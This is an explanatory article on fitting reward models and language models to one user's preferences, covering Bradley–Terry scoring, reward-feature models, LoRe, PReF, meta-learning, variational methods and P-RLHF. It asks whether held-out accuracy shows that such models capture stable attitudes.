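# Modelling one user's preferences in large language models, and whether the models capture stable attitudes

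## What it means to model one person's preferences

Preference modelling means fitting a statistical model to people's past choices to predict their future ones. Economists have long used such models to forecast what people will buy or how they will commute. Developers of large language models use them to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to give answers people like, usually by pooling the choices of many raters. Newer work fits the model to one person's choices, so that an assistant writes, recommends or acts as that person would want.

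A model of one person's preferences can predict their choices well even if it describes the person poorly. The model may be based on a few dozen choices made in one afternoon on one website, and the pattern in those choices might not reflect a lasting trait. How this mismatch arises depends on what data the model learns from and how it learns from them.

### From choices to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, whose scores are meant to reflect how much people would prefer an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

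Raters supply choices and never scores, so the reward model needs an assumption that links the two. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all recorded choices as small as possible. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines the penalty for each choice as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

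The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score has no natural zero, and a 5 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. This does little harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the best course of action.

The size of the gaps between scores is harder to determine, because people also differ in how consistently they choose. A common extension multiplies the gap by a number β that stands for consistency. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a β of 1 describes a careful rater and a β of 0 someone who clicks at random. If one person's scores for A and B are 2 and 1, with a β of 1, and another's are 4 and 2, with a β of one half, the second person's preference is twice as strong, but both pick A 73% of the time. More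 comparisons will not separate them, because doubling every score and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Transport economists have the same problem with their choice models. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that the data identify only the product of the two quantities, and adds that the scale still exists even though it cannot be estimated.

Researchers work around this by convention. Shejole and colleagues centre the scores on zero and rescale them to a standard size after each round of fitting. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much one user cares about each of several qualities of an answer, forcing those weights to add up to one and using a separate "temperature" to absorb the noise. These conventions make the calculations possible, but they cannot show which of the two people made the choices. When many raters judge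 the same items by a shared standard, researchers can at least compare how noisy the raters are, which is how Shejole and colleagues identify spammers. They can't make that comparison when each person has their own scores.

Noise in a user's choices is also useful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that perfectly consistent choices reveal only a ranking, while noisy ones also carry information about how much better one option is than another. If a user picks A over B nine times in ten and A over C six times in ten, they probably prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer A to C. That inference holds only if the user was equally careful in both comparisons. A user who takes the safe option 55% of the time may hardly mind risk, or may dislike it strongly but have stopped reading the questions.

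### Why one reward model drifts towards the average rater

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Suppose each group always picks its favourite. The direct answer then wins 60% of comparisons in the pooled data, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score gap is 0.41, a mild preference for directness that no rater has. RLHF then trains the language model towards the higher-scoring answer, so the model almost always answers directly, even for the 40% of users who would always choose the answer with caveats.

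Barreto and colleagues describe the pooled model as equivalent to assuming a single user who holds the average preference. In their example, 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that cannot tell users apart must either always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of users every time, or mix the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. Distinguishing between users avoids this because each can get the answer they prefer.

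Pooling takes little account of how much is at stake for each person, so "average" describes the result only loosely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. The information is worth an average of 1.2 units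 per user, but it loses four comparisons in five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested the effect of averaging preferences in a small, controlled, noise-free setting. Learning rewards separately for each preference group raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. These results show that the mechanism works as described, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

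Barreto and colleagues show that where users agree, a model that distinguishes between them will generally need more data to reach the same error as one that pools their data. Personalisation helps when people disagree, but it is limited by how many choices one person is willing to make.

### Three ways to fit a model to one user

Developers can have a reward model score answers separately for each user. The model takes in who is asking as well as the answer, so the same answer can score differently for two users. The scores affect what a user receives only if another step uses them, for instance by drafting several answers and sending the one that scores highest for that user.

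Developers can instead change the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, for each user. Storing a full copy of a large model for each person would cost far too much, so developers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user, and leave the rest of the model fixed. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) puts adapters at less than 1% of the model's parameters.

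The option that takes the least compute leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a record of the user's past choices, or a plain instruction such as "keep it short", to the prompt. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) groups methods in much the same way, by whether they work on the objective, the model or the input, and *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) uses a similar grouping.

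Long histories do not fit in the text a model can read at once, so a system must summarise them and lose detail. Gârbacea adds that prompts change surface behaviour more easily than the reasoning beneath it. Instructions also depend on users knowing what they want and being able to put it into words. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that instructing a model will fail to match a user's attitude to risk to the extent that she does not know that attitude or cannot describe it. In practice, systems combine methods. For example, Shen and colleagues infer one user's weights from pairwise choices, then blend ready-made adapters in those proportions.

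To learn from choices, these methods need data that record who chose what, and much of the field's data on real people comes from PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted a language model to behave. They then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. Participants chose the topics, but the researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on earlier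 scores. The task took 70 minutes on average and produced fewer than 50 rated answers per person. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses but still leans white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not drive the ratings.

### Values, beliefs and attitudes to risk

PRISM also shows why "preference" needs careful definition, since what participants said mattered to them in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguish stated preferences, which a person reports; revealed preferences, which best explain what the person does; and deep preferences, which would best satisfy the person's deepest values and commitments. Clatterbuck and colleagues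 set deep preferences aside because no one has a good way to elicit them. A slider rating does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It records a response to an actual answer, but the rating has no consequences for the participant. Kirk and colleagues call it a "contextual" preference to distinguish it from revealed preferences in the economists' sense.

An attitude is a lasting disposition that explains many of a person's choices. A risk attitude is the weight a person gives to possible losses and gains when the outcome is uncertain, apart from what they value and what they believe. Economists often measure it with lotteries, which are choices among stated sums at stated odds, but a choice about dinner can illustrate it too.

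Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A is new and exciting but takes no reservations, while restaurant B is mediocre but can be booked. Both diners value a meal at A more than twice as much as a meal at B, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Nate tries A and Kate books B. If a meal at A is worth 10 to each of them, a meal at B is worth 4, and a failed evening is worth 0, then the probability-weighted average is 5 for trying A and 4 for booking B. Anyone who goes by the average should therefore try A. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Clatterbuck and colleagues use, can account for Kate's choice while giving her the same values and beliefs as Nate. It shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst case, for example by squaring it. The 50% chance then counts as 25%, which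 lowers the value of trying A to 2.5 and makes B the better choice.

One can object that the two diners do not value the restaurants equally, because Kate also values certainty and her score for B should include it. Many economists do treat risk as part of value in this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues answer with a third diner, Tate, who has no feelings about risk but dislikes the food at A, so he books B too. A model with one number per restaurant may treat Kate and Tate as the same customer. If A starts taking reservations, Kate should switch and Tate should not, but the model cannot predict which of them will. Whatever its standing in decision theory, this answer seems more useful than the objection for anyone building an assistant, because an assistant will keep facing situations in which the odds have changed but the user's tastes have not.

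Kate's booking alone would not show what she prefers, because choices reflect preferences, beliefs and mistakes together. She might have booked B because she likes the food there, because she is less confident than Nate of getting a table at A, or because she tapped the wrong button.

### Four checks

Two terms from psychology, reliability and validity, help to judge a measurement of an attitude. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater may answer with perfect consistency and still be rating something other than what the researchers intended.

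The same paper draws on decades of survey research to list marks of a genuine preference. Such a preference is stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what people do and fits with their related attitudes. These marks give four checks for a preference that a model has supposedly learned. The last is applied as a test on new subject matter.

The first test is repetition, also called a retest, which means asking the same person the same question again after some time. Kate should book B again next month. If she answers differently, she may still have had an attitude the first time, since people change as they gain experience or come under pressure, but a model of her earlier preferences is then of limited use. The answers don't have to match every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of cases can be a real but weak preference.

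A question can be reworded without changing the facts it describes. For example, "a 50% chance of getting a table" and "a 50% chance of being turned away" describe the same odds. If switching between them changes the model's prediction of Kate's choice, the model may have learned the phrasing of the question rather than her preference.

A model of someone's preferences transfers if what it learned in one domain holds in another. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether the features that explain someone's taste in rap also explain her taste in opera; if they do not, the system needs data on both. An assistant may learn nothing about how its user wants to invest from her caution about restaurants. A model can fail to transfer even when the person's attitude is stable, because the attitude may be narrow.

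Comparison with real behaviour is the hardest of the four to arrange. It compares the model's predictions, or the person's answers in a study, with what the person does when the choice affects their own money, time or meals.

Most papers on personalised models report held-out accuracy, which is the share of a person's choices, kept back from training, that the model predicts correctly. This is a sensible test of whether the model has learned anything beyond its training examples. But the held-back choices usually come from the same session, interface and sort of question as the rest, so any quirk of that setting affects both the training and test data. For example, a model can easily predict the choices of a user who tends to click whichever answer appears first. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn framing effects and other artefacts of this kind instead of values.

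Surface features raise the same difficulty. These are properties, such as length or format, that predict a choice without being the reason for it. Suppose a user always picks the more cautious answer, and in the data the cautious answer is always the longer one. A model that has learned that the user likes caution and a model that has learned that the user likes length will both score 100% on the held-out choices. Their predictions differ only for a short cautious answer, and the data contain none. Shen and colleagues prove, for their own method, that no number of comparisons gives direct information about differences that the compared answers never displayed.

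A low score is also ambiguous. If a person facing the same pair would choose A three times in four, even a perfect model predicts only 75% of the choices correctly. A mediocre model of someone who always makes the same choice could also score 75%. Telling these cases apart requires a retest, and raters contradict themselves often enough for the difference to matter.

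## Reward features, or a user described by a set of weights

One person will usually supply a few dozen choices at most, far too few to train a language model with billions of parameters. The reward-feature model, which Barreto and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, gets round this by having all users share one large network. The network turns each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers called features. Each user has a list of weights of the same length, and only the weights differ from person to person. To score answer $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $h$, the model multiplies each feature by the user's weight for it and adds up the results, an operation known as a dot product:

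$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Suppose answers have two features, caution and length, and one answer has values of 0.8 for caution and 0.5 for length. A user with weights (2, −1), who likes caution and dislikes length, gives it a score of 1.1. A user with weights (0, 1), who likes length and is indifferent to caution, gives it 0.5. Because the score is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry probability that a user prefers one answer to another depends only on the user's weights and the difference between the answers in each feature.

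### Learning the features, then fitting a new user

Training uses ordinary RLHF comparisons, each tagged with the rater's anonymous ID. Barreto and colleagues started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, and replaced its final layer with one output per feature. They gave each rater a weight vector, then adjusted the network and all the weight vectors together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Nobody specifies the features in advance and raters don't explain their choices, so the features have no names, and "caution" in the example above is only a convenient label.

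The developer has to choose how many features to use. If there are too few, the model cannot capture how raters differ, but if there are too many, it can become a separate reward model for each rater, and nothing it has learned will carry over to anyone else.

To fit a new user, the developer freezes the network and adjusts only that user's weights. Because each answer's features are then fixed, the task becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which any solution better than its neighbours is also the best overall. With 32 features, the developer fits 32 numbers per user rather than the network's two billion.

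### Why more raters help more than more choices

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can stray from its error on new people and new prompts. For $m$ raters who each make $n$ choices, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

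The error here is a penalty rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the penalty varies across one rater's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average penalty varies across raters. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, so collecting more choices from the same raters reduces only that source of error, while adding raters reduces both.

Suppose, for illustration, that $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and the confidence level is 95%. With a hundred raters making ten choices each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited choices from the same raters would lower it only to 0.042. A thousand raters making one choice each would lower it to 0.020, with the same total number of choices as the first design.

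For a fixed number of choices, then, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different rater. Collecting data this way would suit the reward-feature model poorly, because a single choice gives almost no information about a rater's weights. To apply the theory to their model, Barreto and colleagues assume that each person also supplies a few more choices for setting the weights. It is still better to have many people with modest histories than a few people with long ones, and PRISM roughly fits that pattern.

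The derivation assumes that each person's choices are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even a low bound therefore guarantees nothing about a user's new choices if their tastes have changed.

### Experiments on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They drew about 61,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with competing answers. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels and how often neighbouring words alliterate. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different users, and always picks the answer with the higher total score. The network never received the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the users' choices.

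A model with 32 features was trained on 60 simulated raters and tested on predicting the choices of 500 new users. A single reward model trained on the pooled data reached 62.6%.

| Choices supplied by the new user | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one, so a new user would have been better off with the average rater's preferences. With ten choices, the personalised model did better. The gain from 30 to 90 choices is small compared with the uncertainty in the figure for 30, about 8 percentage points either way.

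Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to features taken from the pooled model, but accuracy rose only slightly, to 62.9%. This is probably because opposite tastes cancel in pooled data. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length does not help predict the average choice, so training does not push the network to represent it. Rater labels matter during training because they preserve these disagreements.

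Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large commercial models from 2024, predicted a user's choices no better than chance when given ten of that user's past choices in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the models were ignoring the examples and applying their own standard of quality. To test this, they defined a user who cared only about helpfulness. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, which fits the suspicion. Newer models may use such examples better.

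Better prediction also led to better answers. The researchers generated 40 candidate answers per prompt and had the pooled and personalised models each pick one. The simulated user preferred the personalised model's pick more often, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

These simulated users never make mistakes, and their preferences depend only on properties of the text. The experiment shows that a few dozen choices can recover a fixed weighting of such properties, but it cannot show that the method recovers attitudes, because the simulated users have none. A second experiment replaced users with existing reward models, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But each reward model standing in for a user had been trained on many people's pooled choices, so this experiment did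 not involve individuals either.

### Two versions tested on people

Two other groups developed nearly the same design at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows from recommender systems the idea of a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer. Most cells are empty, but if every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, a handful of entries is enough to estimate the rest. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, and the basic rows serve as the features.

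Their main change is to require that the weights are not negative and add up to one. This keeps scores on a common scale, but it limits the preferences the model can represent. The model can represent a user's dislike of length only if one of the features rewards brevity. It also cannot make all the weights small for a user who often clicks at random, so it has to represent that user as having conflicting preferences.

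Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 40 paid annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the features from 20 annotators, then used 50 choices from each of the other 20 to fit that person's weights. Accuracy for the new annotators was 66–67%, compared with 60–64% for a pooled model. On PRISM, they learned features from 643 participants and fitted weights for another 643. Accuracy for the new participants was 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model.

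The ten-point gain for new PRISM participants is surprising because they had supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, and five choices were too few for Barreto's simulated users. Real people's tastes may vary in fewer ways than 13 independent likes and dislikes, in which case each choice reveals more. We still can't learn much about any one participant from four choices. Both results also come from held-back choices in the same dataset, so neither includes a retest.

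Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF and focus on making the fit stable. Learning features and weights together is difficult because the score multiplies one by the other, and different random starting values can lead to quite different models. The researchers therefore start with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and then refine the result. They also penalize large weights.

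The first step of Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. PRISM has no such overlap because each participant held their own conversations. The researchers therefore had language models play the part of users, which gave them 50 preferences per prompt, so their PRISM results are partly about simulated people.

They also point out that the split into features and weights is not unique. A user might have a weight of 2 on caution and 0 on length. If the two features are replaced with "caution plus length" and "caution minus length", weights of 1 and 1 give every answer the same score, yet the user now appears to care equally about two things. The user's choices don't favour either description. A large weight on a learned feature therefore isn't evidence of an attitude until someone has established what the feature tracks, and even then another set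 of features would have predicted the choices just as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small trial with 28 volunteers. They learned the features from simulated users, each of whom had two traits, such as liking short answers. Each volunteer then made 15 choices to set their weights and 15 more as a test, without knowing when the test began. In the test, volunteers preferred an answer adapted to them over GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

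This is direct evidence that the method can please real people after a short exchange, but weaker evidence that the weights described them as individuals. The alternative was always the default answer, never one adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the advantage could come from changes that most people would have liked.

### Caution or length?

Consider again the user whose preferred answers are always both more cautious and longer, and suppose they exceed the rejected answers by one unit of each. The difference in features is then (1, 1) in every training pair, so the gap in scores is the sum of the two weights. Because the user never chooses the other way, training would keep increasing this sum. Suppose training stops when the sum is 2, at which point the model assigns a probability of 88% to each of the user's choices.

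Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) both add up to 2, but the first set describes a user who wants caution and is indifferent to length, and the second describes the reverse. The two users prefer different answers only when the more cautious answer is the shorter one, so that the difference in features is (1, −1).

| Weights (caution, length) | Chance of picking the cautious answer when it is longer | Chance of picking the cautious answer when it is shorter |
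|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |

Neither held-out accuracy nor more pairs of the same kind can distinguish these three sets of weights, even though they predict different preferences among answers that the user may well receive. In the ambiguity that Shenfeld and colleagues describe, by contrast, two descriptions of a user give the same predictions for every possible answer.

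An assistant that uses the wrong description of a user will make the wrong substitutions. It would give a long, casual reply with no warnings to someone who wants warnings about a drug's side effects, or a short list of dangers to someone who just likes thorough answers.

The weights the system ends up with depend on details of the fitting method that have nothing to do with the user. A penalty on large weights, like the one in PReF, favours (1, 1) because its squares add up to 2, while those of (2, 0) add up to 4. The weights alone don't show whether the resulting 50% prediction means that the user values both qualities equally or that no one has found out which of them matters.

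Weights of (2, 0) would show only that the user responds to something other than length. An apparent preference for cautious text might be a preference for a polite or professional tone. Preferring cautious text also isn't enough to infer how the user weighs risks, which requires observing choices in which the odds vary.

### Choosing comparisons that tell explanations apart

Showing the user a short cautious answer beside a long incautious one tests whether caution or length explains their choices. If the two explanations were equally plausible beforehand, picking the short cautious answer raises the probability of the caution explanation to 88%. A second such choice raises it to 98%. If cautious answers are nearly always longer, waiting for such pairs to turn up could take a long time.

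Shenfeld and colleagues automate the search with active learning, in which the system picks each question in light of the answers so far. Their rule looks for the pair whose predicted score gap could be furthest from the truth, given the weights that the data still allow. It keeps a running record of the information collected:

$$H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}+cI$$

Here $d_s$ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer, and $c$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each comparison adds information only along the direction of its own feature difference. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference $d$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$, and the system asks about the most uncertain pair.

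In the caution-and-length example, with $c$ set to 1, fifteen training pairs leave an uncertainty of 0.69 about another pair of the same kind and 1.41 about a pair that separates the two qualities. After 150 training pairs, the first uncertainty falls to 0.25 and the second is still 1.41, so the rule selects the separating pair. Shenfeld and colleagues then generate two answers whose difference in features is as close as possible to the one they want, so the pair does not have to exist already. In their tests on simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

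The method can separate only qualities that the features already separate. If caution and length also rose together in the choices used to train the shared network, the network may have learned one feature for both. The system could not then represent uncertainty about which of the two the user prefers, so it would never select a pair of answers to find out. To prevent this, developers have to include short cautious answers and long incautious ones in the network's training data before modelling any individual user.

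A well-chosen set of questions also doesn't replace a retest. The formula gives an answer the same value whether it comes a minute or a month after the previous one, so nothing in the formula leads a system to ask again later.

### Starting from what other users have in common

When data are scarce, the starting point of the fit strongly affects the result. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which keeps the weighted features but learns the weights that every new user starts with.

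The method splits each training user's choices into two parts. An inner loop starts from the shared weights and adapts them to the user with a few steps of gradient descent on the first part. An outer loop measures how well the adapted weights predict the second part, then adjusts the shared starting weights and the features so that the next round of adaptation works better. Training therefore favors starting weights that can be adapted to a user from only a few choices, and these may differ from the weights that suit the average user.

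In the caution-and-length example, the feature difference is always (1, 1), so each step of gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), while weights that start at (1.2, 0.2) end at (1.5, 0.5). With the second set, the model predicts a 73% chance that the user will pick a short cautious answer over a long incautious one. The prediction favours caution over length only because the starting weights did, and those came from other people. It may still be a sensible guess if most people who make such choices do care about caution.

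Cai and colleagues also worry that a method trained for good average performance will neglect unusual users, so their outer loop gives more weight to users whose choices are predicted badly. This helps someone with rare but settled tastes. But a user who answers carelessly or keeps changing their mind will also be hard to predict, and a high error on a few choices is not enough to tell which kind of user is getting the extra weight.

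### A range of possible users instead of one

A single set of weights doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to represent this. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder, a network that compresses its input, turns a user's past choices into a code, which the reward model takes as input alongside the answer. The code is a probability distribution, so it can be narrow when a user's preferences seem clear and wide when they don't. But Bose and colleagues found that the codes hardly changed as users supplied more choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to treating each user in isolation. With few choices from each user, the encoder may give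 everyone nearly the same code, which would return the reward model to scoring answers for an average rater.

Lee and colleagues combine the idea with weighted features. Their encoder turns each of a user's choices into a bell curve, whose centre is an estimate about the user and whose width shows how uncertain that estimate is. The method merges the curves, counting narrower ones more heavily. If one choice suggests a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another suggests 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the merged estimate is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The method compares the merged curve with a small set of curves that all users share, one for each style of preference. Styles whose curves are closer to the user's get larger weights, and the weights add up to one.

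The method also makes less confident predictions when the styles disagree. Let $\mu$ be the weighted average of the score gaps that the styles give to a pair of answers, and let $s^2$ be the weighted variance of those gaps. The predicted chance of picking the first answer is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

Suppose a user has a weight of 0.75 on a caution style and 0.25 on a length style. If the cautious answer is also longer, both styles give it a lead of 2, so the variance is zero and the predicted probability that the user prefers it is 88%. If the cautious answer is shorter, the caution style gives it a lead of 2 and the length style a lead of −2. The weighted average is 1, which would ordinarily mean 73%, but the variance between the styles reduces the prediction to 66%. When Lee and colleagues replaced this formula with the ordinary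 Bradley–Terry penalty in training, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%.

The width of the user's own curve does not show whether the user's choices contradict each other. As one would hope, Lee and colleagues show a narrower curve for a PRISM participant with 19 consistent choices (width 0.24) than for one with three (width 0.75). But the encoder sets the width for each choice separately, and the merging formula calculates the combined width from those widths alone. Two contradictory choices therefore shift the centre of the curve but leave it just as narrow as two that agree, provided that each choice looked equally clear on its own.

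Each additional choice also narrows the merged curve, whatever the choice was about. If a user has only seen pairs in which the cautious answer is longer, the curve keeps narrowing even though we can't tell from the choices whether the user is responding to caution or to length.

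## P-RLHF and personal adapters, or fine-tuning the language model for each user

The reward-feature model leaves the language model that writes the answers unchanged. Developers can instead train that language model on the user's choices between answers or on text the user has written.

### Training on choices without a reward model

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called personalised RLHF, or P-RLHF. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 technique that trains a language model on pairwise choices without first fitting a reward model.

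Ordinary RLHF rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting away from the model it started as. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $\beta$ now stand for the strength of the penalty instead of a rater's consistency. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

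where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels. For a rater who preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the DPO loss is therefore

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

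Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap in implied reward is then 0.69, which gives a predicted 67% chance that the rater picks the preferred answer and a loss of 0.41. The loss doesn't depend on who made the choice, so opposite tastes average out just as they do in a pooled reward model.

### Adding the user to the loss

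Language models turn each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. P-RLHF gives each user a block of extra embeddings that don't correspond to real words, and places it in front of the prompt. These embeddings start out tied only to the user's ID, and training adjusts them together with the language model. If the user has also supplied a description, such as their age or how they want the model to behave, P-RLHF adds it as ordinary text.

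In the simplest version, user $i$'s block is $e_i=e_0+o_i$, where $e_0$ is shared by all users and $o_i$ is a personal offset. Another version mixes a few shared blocks in different proportions for each user, much as the reward-feature model puts personal weights on shared features.

Write $t$ for the user's description and $u$ for an ID, with 0 reserved for a generic user. The gap in implied reward now depends on the user:

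$$m_u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x,t,u)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x,t,u)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}$$

The personalised loss for a choice by user $i$ is

$$L_P=-\alpha\log\sigma(m_i)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, training gives each choice equal weight as the choice of the person who made it and as a choice of the generic user. The generic user's block $e_0$ is therefore trained on everyone's choices, and it is used for people with no history. These newcomers get roughly the answers ordinary DPO would have given them, unless they supply a description, which the model can take into account.

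### Three experiments

Li and colleagues first simulated users with opposite preferences for summary length. They took comparisons of Reddit summaries from ten paid annotators and replaced the real choices, so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. The training data contained 23,299 comparisons, or about 2,300 per annotator.

| Held-out accuracy | Ordinary DPO | P-RLHF |
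|---|---|---|
| Seven annotators who prefer long summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Three annotators who prefer short summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Annotators absent from training | 55.4% | 55.3% |

New annotators gained nothing because the model treated them all as the generic user. Dropping the generic user from the loss raised accuracy for the original ten annotators from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for new annotators then fluctuated widely during training.

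For the three simulated annotators who preferred short summaries, the trained model wrote nothing, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour. It is ideal for these simulated users, because they always choose the shorter answer and an empty answer is the shortest possible. A real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, but if both summaries in every pair were long enough to be useful, that person's choices would look the same as the simulated ones. The accuracy of 94.4% does not measure this difference.

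The version with shared blocks also shows that the number of blocks needed for a good fit can differ from the number of kinds of people. This population had two kinds, but two shared blocks predicted only 72.8% of the ten annotators' choices, while five predicted 91.1%.

The next experiment used six preference profiles in opposing pairs, such as concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 made between 8,239 and 9,356 choices for each profile, and P-RLHF was trained on these choices without a written description of the profiles. GPT-4 then judged answers to 50 new instructions. On average, it preferred P-RLHF's answers to those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time, and to those of the starting model with the user's preference stated in the prompt 70% of the time. The second figure was only 48% for the profile with a preference for very informative answers. Thousands of choices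 therefore usually conveyed a preference better than one sentence did, at least to a small model from 2023. But GPT-4 both made the choices and judged the answers, so P-RLHF may partly have learned how GPT-4 interprets each profile.

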